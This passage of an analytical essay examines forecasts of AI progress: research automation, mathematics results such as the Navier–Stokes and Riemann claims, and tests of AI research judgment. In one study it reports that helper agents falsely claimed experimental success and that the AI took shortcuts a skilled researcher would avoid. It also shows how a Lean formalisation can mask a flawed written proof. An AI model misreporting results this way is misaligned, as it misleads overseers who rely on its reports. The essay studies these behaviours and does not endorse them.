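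METR's assumptions are deliberately conservative, since they don't allow automated tasks to substitute for the others at all. The model also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which speeds up research independently of automated coders.

One main reply from modellers who expect a fast loop is that taste reduces the need for computing power, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. The AI Futures Model already assumes that experiments will be the bottleneck, so most of its later acceleration comes from taste. But this reply works only once AI has good taste, so it doesn't explain how the first automated coders would acquire it.

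Lifland's suggestion that companies could switch to research that needs less computing power does apply to automated coders with mediocre research taste. A company could have them run thousands of small experiments and use the results to plan larger ones. Nobody knows how much of the progress on judgment could come from small experiments. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that the feedback from fully automated research could overcome diminishing returns. That argument applies after AI has automated all of the research, but the gap opens earlier, when AI can do only the coding.

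### A model without a separate skill called taste

In the median simulation of METR's simpler model, AI automates 99% of AI research by 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its earlier level. The model's developer thought that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it down. He had spent about 15 hours on the model, and most of its settings are educated guesses.

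The model doesn't separate research taste from engineering. Its developer regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he leaves out the taste that would come later. A programmer deciding which part of a system to build first makes a similar choice, on a smaller scale, to a researcher deciding which experiment to run first. If he is right, there may be no clear point at which coding is automated and only taste remains, and the gap would appear as a slow final stage in the automation of research.

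Greenblatt's trials, in which AI did months of software work but made little progress on a research problem, suggest that AI can be much better at software work than at research. The simpler model can't show how long this gap would last. It does show that AI research could become enormously more productive even if people always did a small share of the work, because that happens in its simulations without automation ever reaching 100%.

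METR also criticised the AI Futures Model for depending too much on time horizons. One setting determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Hilton thought it unreasonable to give a faster-than-exponential curve even 5% weight based on the measurements so far. One of the modellers replied that he mostly agreed about the data, but argued on conceptual grounds that once an AI has the general skills to manage long projects, going from one year to two should be easier than going from one hour to two.

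Kokotajlo's forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034, when he assumed a purely exponential trend. It moved earlier, to 2030, when he used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models.

The summer update partly answered METR's criticism. The AI Futures Project made three separate estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-ups and company revenue, and got similar results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple speed-up model before choosing his settings for the full one.

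None of these methods measures how quickly research taste improves, which matters more for the gap. Forecasters can plot several years of time horizons, but they have no comparable record for research taste.

### Has the loop started?

AI had probably begun to speed up AI research by 2026, though estimates of how much vary widely. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubled programmers' speed was a compromise between very different sources. A METR study had found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of four times. Greenblatt privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole.

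Even large gains in labour might have little effect on progress. METR's simpler model assumes that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of research tasks by January 2026. With an α of 0.21, that would have raised research output by only 6% to 16%.

For the loop to sustain itself, each round of improvement must also make the next one come at least as fast without more people or chips. This is a stricter condition than speeding up research, because a company could double its output with AI and still see progress slow as the remaining ideas got harder to find. Measurements of today's speed-up can't rule this out, since they don't show how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

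### From research taste to other kinds of judgment

Even if the loop produces excellent research taste, it may take longer to produce strategic judgment. In his interview with Greenblatt, Patel set out the argument that it would not take much longer. Under this argument, four or five years' worth of progress at the current pace, starting when AI research is automated, would produce an AI that could do virtually any job better than people, from improving manufacturing at the chipmaker TSMC to outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. If automation tripled the pace, that progress would take about 16 to 20 months.

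The philosopher Toby Ord expects some jobs to take much longer. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he compared a newly trained superintelligence to a very bright university graduate. The AI might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to become as competent as a senior professional. A graduate can be cleverer than everyone else in the office and still not know which customers will leave if prices rise. If an AI also has to learn this from experience, better training methods can shorten this period only by helping it learn more from each experience.

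In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo named two limitations of current AI that he took seriously: it needs far more data than people do, and it doesn't keep learning on the job as they do. He wasn't sure that AI would have to overcome either one to speed up AI research dramatically, and he expected the necessary breakthroughs to come soon after research sped up.

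## How have forecasts about mathematics and coding fared?

Since 2021, forecasters who made numerical predictions about AI's progress in mathematics have mostly underestimated it. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated its progress in coding.

### From school problems to the Olympiad

In 2021 OpenAI tested a model on arithmetic word problems. The model scored 55%, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Mint that he remembered jumping up and down at the result. He said that if someone had described the next five years to him then, he would have called it crazy.

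In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the level the forecasters had predicted for three years later.

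Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had long disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. They wanted a question they disagreed on that would be settled sooner, so they made predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a similar question in a tournament. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3%, while AI experts put it at 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025.

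The result doesn't prove that Christiano's 8% was wrong, because events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen. It does favour the forecasters who gave higher probabilities, in proportion to those probabilities. On this question alone, it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by at least two to one, and over the superforecasters by about seven to one. But all four forecasts were about the same event, so they count as only one surprise, and none of these forecasters thought gold was more likely than not.

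Models took only a little longer to solve research-level problems. On Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 problems out of 43. The two exams were not identical. Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in between, and the original Tier 4 had 50 problems. If Astra had faced seven more problems and failed them all, it would still have scored 84%.

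The table sets the early forecasts beside later ones, including several from earlier in this debate.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters | Summer 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3%, so much too slow |
| Christiano | 2021–22 | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | At least a 16% chance of the same | Happened in July 2025 |
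| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | Happened in July 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Happened in July 2025 |
| L Rudolf L | February 2025 | Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025–26 | Right about the date, wrong about the company |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder in early 2027 | Too fast so far |
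| Hilton | Second half of 2025 | Vastly superhuman mathematics plausible between 2029 and 2033 | Open; Hilton suspects he was too slow |
| Greenblatt | Before March 2026 | Time horizon on easily checked software about 4 times METR's | About 20 times, by his own estimate |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Claude's methods unlikely to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge released a proof in November, perhaps by other methods |

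The rows about prize problems depend on what counts as a solution, because AI companies announced results in autumn 2026 much faster than mathematicians could study them.

### Navier–Stokes: a checked theorem and an unchecked paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), an unreleased model proved that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official rules allow such a force in a proof of breakdown, so the proof would settle the prize question. It would leave open whether a flow can break down without an external force.

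OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the result into Lean and verify it. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

Outside mathematicians mostly accepted the result but criticized how the paper was written. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University,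 said the 166-page paper was not written for humans and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) pointed out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean checks only the proof in the Lean files, which may differ from the proof in the paper. As an example, they took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and gave Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the false argument was sound.

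Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's files. At one point the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the Lean files need *m* + 5, which makes their result weaker. At another point, the Lean files prove a different bound by a different argument. The three mathematicians conclude that Lean supports the theorem and that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

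This mismatch matters little for scoring a forecast that AI would solve the problem, provided the Lean files contain the right theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in November that Hansen thinks they do. OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the result, because they may spend months studying a written argument that no program has checked.

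### Hundreds of papers and half a prize problem

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the number of correct new theorems may be well below 722. Mint reports that in August the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested to a colleague that AI might one day settle the Unique Games Conjecture, on which she had worked for more than a decade, and he thought she was joking. The papers OpenAI released two months later included a solution.

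Three more announcements followed on 26 October. In one, OpenAI claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around, in any number of dimensions. In another, it claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both claims so that experts could study it.

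The third claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To win the prize, a solver must show that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense and prove that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed only to have shown existence, and asked five outside physicists to assess its work. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

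The physicists checked that the theorem in the Lean files, which run to about a million lines, corresponded to the first part of the problem. They published those files, so others can check them too. They did not release the 1,147-page written proof, and said they did not claim to understand it fully. Their check and the published files are stronger confirmation than a company's announcement, although OpenAI chose the committee.

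### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced the Riemann proof himself rather than through the company, posting a four-page note and the Lean files on his own website. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that day that Anthropic had made no public statement.

Anthropic's page on the subject dates from August and describes a smaller result. The company had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude produced a new partial result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis. It also said it didn't expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recalled when Alpöge made his claim three months later. That statement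 could still be true if the November proof relied on other methods. But Anthropic had access to Claude's newest internal versions and gave no public hint that a proof was so close.

People checking the Riemann proof had an advantage over those checking the Navier–Stokes paper, because Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis written by other people. International Business Times reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement, and separate programs then checked the proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all of these checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Alpöge also released no conventional paper, so there was no written argument that the Lean files could contradict.

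Five days after his announcement, a team at Anthropic released a version with 76,000 lines of code instead of 17 million. The shorter version should be easier to study, but as of early December no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, considers a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. It therefore can't award a prize for the Riemann proof before December 2028. Forecasters who wait for the institute would have to mark every prediction about 2026 as a failure, so a formal proof whose statement outsiders have checked is a more useful standard.

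| Result, all from 2026 | What outsiders have confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (OpenAI, 8 September) | Lean accepts a proof, and mathematicians generally believe the theorem | Whether the written proof is correct |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, 6 October) | No overall count of confirmed results | Especially the papers without Lean proofs |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI, 26 October) | Neither, as of early November | Both, with experts starting to study them |
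| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI, 26 October) | Five physicists accepted the match between the Lean theorem and the problem | The unpublished written proof, and the whole mass-gap question |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof | A complete readable account |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November) | Nothing yet | The whole proof |

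### L Rudolf L was nearly right, and Hilton's date is still ahead

By this standard, L Rudolf L's prediction of a solved prize problem in 2025–26 came true. He named Google DeepMind, but the results came from OpenAI and an Anthropic employee. If anything, his timeline was slightly slow, since he expected "a few more" in 2027 and AI had already contributed to formal proofs of two prize problems and half of a third by December 2026.

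He was further off about the method. He described a specialised proof search, but OpenAI used a general model whose agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. Nearly 100 agents using the same model also produced a result on the related Euler equations in about 50 hours. The success of a general model is somewhat better evidence that skills transfer than the success of a narrow proof-search system would have been, because a narrow system could become superhuman without affecting the rest of AI.

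AI may have brought forward the solution to Navier–Stokes, the first prize problem it solved, by less than the problem's fame suggests. Human mathematicians were already getting close, and Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next prize problem solved. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of AI's speed, because many experts had seen no clear way to solve it and so had spent little time on it.

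Hilton's milestone is harder to score because it concerns how reliably a system solves difficult problems in general. The system he describes would need only a couple of hours for a very hard proof, whereas OpenAI's agents took 88 hours over Navier–Stokes. The effort cost $15 million, according to a Guardian figure repeated in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for about six weeks.

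Neither case shows how often such a system would fail. OpenAI first tried all the open prize problems, and the September announcement covered a solution to only one, but that isn't a fair measure of the failure rate because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The 722 manuscripts could provide a better estimate if mathematicians knew how many problems the model had attempted and how many of its solutions survived checking. A cleaner test would give the model up to two hours to prove each of a few hundred theorems that people had proved after its training data ended.

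Hilton's remark that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace is therefore a judgment about the trend. His range of 2029 to 2033 will prove too slow only if a system meets his definition before 2029. The record makes that look more likely than it did when he wrote. It also supports Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who is married to Moshkovitz. He told Mint that progress is faster than people expect, even after they adjust for having underestimated it last time.

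### AI 2027 was too fast, but its authors' medians may be too slow

The *AI 2027* scenario is the clearest exception in the table. Its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later revised the estimate to around 75%.

These percentages imply a fairly short delay. The scenario came out in April 2025, and its superhuman coder arrives 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become about 35, and the coder arrives in March 2028. At 75%, they become about 31, and the coder arrives around November 2027. The calculation assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace throughout. That is a strong assumption, because AI in the scenario speeds up its own development, and an early shortfall could delay that acceleration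 as well.

The score also combines different kinds of quantities, such as benchmark results and company revenue. A company could earn what the scenario predicted while its models fell behind the scenario on software tasks, or the reverse. The authors also chose how to grade their own work, so the grading could be generous even if they tried to be fair.

*AI 2027* describes one possible course of events, and its timeline was faster than some of its authors expected. Lifland, one of its authors, originally gave 2030 as his median for the arrival of a superhuman coder. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the coder would arrive about two years before that median, even though progress was slower than in the scenario.

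The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier, which makes it hard to identify a consistent bias. All of those dates are still in the future.

### Greenblatt expected 4 and found 20

Greenblatt erred in the opposite direction. In the Redwood Research post, he said a key error was his estimate of the ratio of time horizons on easily checked software tasks to those on METR's suite, which he raised from 4 to 20.

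It was part of a larger revision. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done much better than he expected. He regarded a couple of strong models as normal variation until Opus 4.6 also exceeded his expectations. He had thought progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. His probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 nearly doubled, from around 15%. Ajeya Cotra of METR also found that she had underestimated AI's software skills.

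The ratio of 20 is better evidence of the gap than faster progress alone would be, because it compares the same models on two kinds of work. Uniformly faster progress would have lengthened both horizons and left the ratio near four. Greenblatt therefore underestimated both how uneven the models' abilities were and how quickly they improved.

The ratio implies a rough lag. METR's horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, a fourfold difference takes two doublings, or seven months, to make up, and a twentyfold difference takes a little over four, or about 15 months. Greenblatt also thought that horizons on tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. That would make them 40 to 60 times shorter than on easily checked tasks, a lag of 19 to 21 months.

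These lags are measured against the level that easily checked work had reached in early 2026, and they depend heavily on how fast performance on the slower tasks improves. If the time horizon on those tasks doubled only every seven months, closing the twentyfold gap would take two and a half years. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, so even this figure is little direct evidence about research taste.

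The ratio also rests on weak measurements, because Greenblatt compared one informal estimate with another. One of his readers argued that a task worth years of labour can be done as a long series of small repairs. If so, the true ratio might be much smaller than 20. The evidence on his forecast that the horizon on easy tasks would reach years to decades by the end of 2026 is also weak. The bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt represents only weeks of an engineer's work, which is too little to test the forecast.

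### How much of a pattern is there?

Steinhardt's forecasters, the superforecasters and most of the experts were predicting AI in general terms, often by extending past trends, and their forecasts were clearly too slow. The forecasts by L Rudolf L and in *AI 2027*, which were nearly right or too fast, came from people who already expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Some of the apparent difference between mathematics and coding may therefore come from who made the forecasts, although Greenblatt expected rapid progress and was still too slow about coding.

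The record also overrepresents surprises, because people remember a forecast of a 2% chance when the event happens. Predictions that AI would soon transform mathematics have often failed without attracting much notice. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They were wrong by decades. Forecasts have tended to underestimate progress since 2021, when developers began to spend heavily on training models in mathematics, but a new obstacle could end that pattern.

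Edward Witten, a physicist and mathematician who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that he guessed a solution to the mass gap problem was "pretty far off", though he admitted that he might end up sounding foolish. His forecast has not yet been resolved.

### What early mathematics implies about the gap

The length of the gap depends on when AI reaches superhuman coding and mathematics and when it reaches sound judgment. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence mainly about the first date, so an early result in mathematics does not necessarily support a gap forecast.

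When superhuman mathematics arrives earlier than forecast, the gap before reliable judgment may be shorter or longer than expected. Suppose a forecaster expected superhuman mathematics in six years and reliable judgment in nine, a gap of three years, but mathematics takes only three years. If all of AI was progressing twice as fast as the forecaster thought, judgment arrives after four and a half years, and the gap is only 18 months. If mathematics alone sped up, judgment still takes nine years, and the gap is six years.

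Greenblatt's ratio of 20 suggests that checkable work sped up more than other work. The success of OpenAI's general model suggests that at least some of the improvement may have been broader, but neither indicates when AI will develop sound judgment.

People also disagree about what the Riemann proof implies for other abilities. Yudkowsky said that a proof of the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI instead raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such a proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. LeCun took a similar view in a reply quoted by NDTV (2026), noting that AI still can't match a teenager who has just learned to drive.

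The proofs may themselves have required some judgment. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Finding either would normally count as a sign of research taste. But Alpöge guided Claude's work, and OpenAI's staff chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, gave the agents the Euler solution to build on, and passed the most useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Only a run without this help would show how much it mattered.

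The two halves of the Yang–Mills problem come closer to testing labour and taste separately. OpenAI's proof of the first half builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten said that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles, only great complexity, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. On this account, the model mostly supplied an enormous amount of skilled work in a direction a person had already chosen. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the second half, the mass gap, so a model that solved it would probably have to find the direction too. If AI did that soon and without much steering, it would be evidence that AI had developed at least one kind of research taste soon after technical skill, though in a field where a program can still check the result.

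## How have forecasts about judgment fared?

Few forecasts about judgment are precise enough to score. Greenblatt put expert research taste at least several years away but didn't name a test that would show when AI had reached it. L Rudolf L expected models to be "roughly human-level" at long, ambiguous projects, and one of his readers disputed what that would mean. Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because scoring a forecast requires a result that people can check by a certain date and agree on, and judgment matters most where no such result exists.

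The forecasts that can be scored therefore concern tasks that need some judgment but have a fairly clear outcome, such as planning a wedding or winning a forecasting tournament. Most date from 2026, so they cover only months.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

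| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
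| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel of low commercial quality | Probably possible | Make a game as good as some of the best text games | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

Cotra judged that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, both kinds of game task were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. She had given the wedding only a 20% chance, so its absence doesn't make her forecast wrong. She gave five tasks a 20% chance each, so she should have expected one of them to happen by December, and the mathematics paper arguably had by August.

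The order in which AI managed the tasks is better evidence about the gap. AI had arguably managed a mathematics task that Cotra thought unlikely, while nobody could point to a clear case of AI organizing a child's birthday party, which she had thought four times as likely. But a lack of demand could explain the missing example. Cotra felt that all the components already existed, and suspected that getting an AI to do the whole job might take more setup and money than anyone wants to spend on a child's party.

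That explanation doesn't work for the wedding. Cotra thought there was an obvious market for AI wedding planners and that she would have heard about the first success. She expected AI's weak reliability and judgment to matter a great deal in a real project of that size. Caterers who won't negotiate with a machine, or couples who won't let one pay deposits, could also delay AI wedding planning.

Games also test learning from experience during a task, which good judgment requires. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Claude Fable finished a later version in about 50 hours. Slay the Spire, a card game that punishes poor long-term planning, was harder. Even with software built around the game, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

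Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify. She pointed out that this makes them easier for AI, so her list may understate the gap. Even the mathematics result includes a gap. After she announced that AI had beaten her prediction, several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper by themselves. She counted the prediction as beaten because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

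### Greenblatt's attempts to automate research

Greenblatt's trials compare kinds of work more directly than Cotra's list, because he used the same setup for all of them. The AI did months' worth of useful work on easily checked software, but at best a little over a week's worth on an AI research task. One of the software projects nearly matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features.

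He also tried to automate small projects in AI safety research. The system could do pieces of relatively straightforward projects that would have taken a person a day to a few weeks. According to his post for Redwood Research, the biggest obstacle was the system's poor taste. It made somewhat bad choices, or considered a result good when it wasn't.

Greenblatt often got around this by making the AI carry out a project much more thoroughly, so that a lot of low-value work made up for bad choices about what to do. This works if the extra analyses take little compute, but it would be far too expensive if each one required training a large model. A finished project is also weak evidence of taste, since the AI may have completed it by brute force.

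He predicted that AI could soon often automate many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research. Nobody has tested that exact claim, but a Princeton-led group has run a similar test with questions that were much less well specified.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the AI couldn't look up the findings. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the result.

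One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credits for running experiments.

The AI did all the engineering. It repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

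The original authors found the AI's first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the AI tested those ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or picked by hand, and dropped them when they failed. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the data project, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline. After six quick failures in a row, a good researcher might have suspected that the tests were flawed.

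The AI sent its drafts to several AI reviewers, which found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The AI responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of starting again, and it finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as rewards in training, and AI's research taste might improve quickly. However, both papers the AI reviewed were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning.

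Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how it would go, though one skipped the question about how the AI would fail. Their answers are among the few forecasts that cover both engineering and judgment in the same project.

| Possible outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper rated "weak accept" or better | Median chance of 30% | Two clear rejections |
| Some findings of interest to the original authors | Median chance of 60% | Yes, but minor ones |
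| A loop of errors that the AI couldn't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | The AI fixed every obstacle but one |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | 10 of 12 expected them | The AI took them |
| A false report of an experiment's success | 4 of 11 expected it | Helper agents made five false claims, but the main agent caught them all |

The coauthors were too pessimistic about engineering and roughly right about judgment. Two rejections are only weak evidence against a 30% forecast, because two independent papers, each with a 30% chance of acceptance, would both be rejected 49% of the time.

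Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The AI had to submit a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the study's leaders were already known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely, and they disclose this as a possible bias. They released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that has since become public, so other experts can check their reading of it.

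The researchers also repeated the data project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding software. It did better at finding a dataset with real changes in the data, but it repeated most of the other failures. It also managed its budget badly, though in the opposite way, spending $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The rejections therefore show what some of the strongest available models could do in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

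AI-written papers have also passed ordinary peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the company Intology reported that its system had a paper accepted at a major language-research conference after people helped prepare the manuscript. These successes are weaker evidence of taste than they seem. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of twenty poor papers had a 5% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 64% of the time.

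### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic can observe far more AI-assisted research than outsiders can, but their figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit from appearing to make rapid progress.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that OpenAI met the goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to choose a question, so OpenAI could meet the goal without any improvement in research taste. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

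Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. This suggests that the agents still needed a lot of steering, but an intervention could be anything from rescuing a failed project to changing one's mind about a chart. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Tasks that require judgment are probably overrepresented among those excluded.

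OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. But planning would take up little text even if the agents did all of it, since a decision to abandon an experiment fits in one sentence and the code for the next one may run to thousands of lines. The company's description of how it works is more useful evidence, because it shows that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

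Anthropic found that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude leads a piece of work when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next and highest level, Claude would also identify the problem and decide what work was necessary, but Anthropic found no area where it did that. The 26% could therefore rise to nearly 100% while people still chose every problem. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

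Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research taste. The company found 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. *When AI builds itself* reports that the best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64%.

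Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude had better judgment than they did. Even the April model failed to improve on the researchers' bad choice in about a third of cases. With 129 cases, chance alone could move the figure by about eight percentage points in either direction. The rise between the two models is still some evidence of improvement, though a judge from the same family of models might score newer ones higher for how they write.

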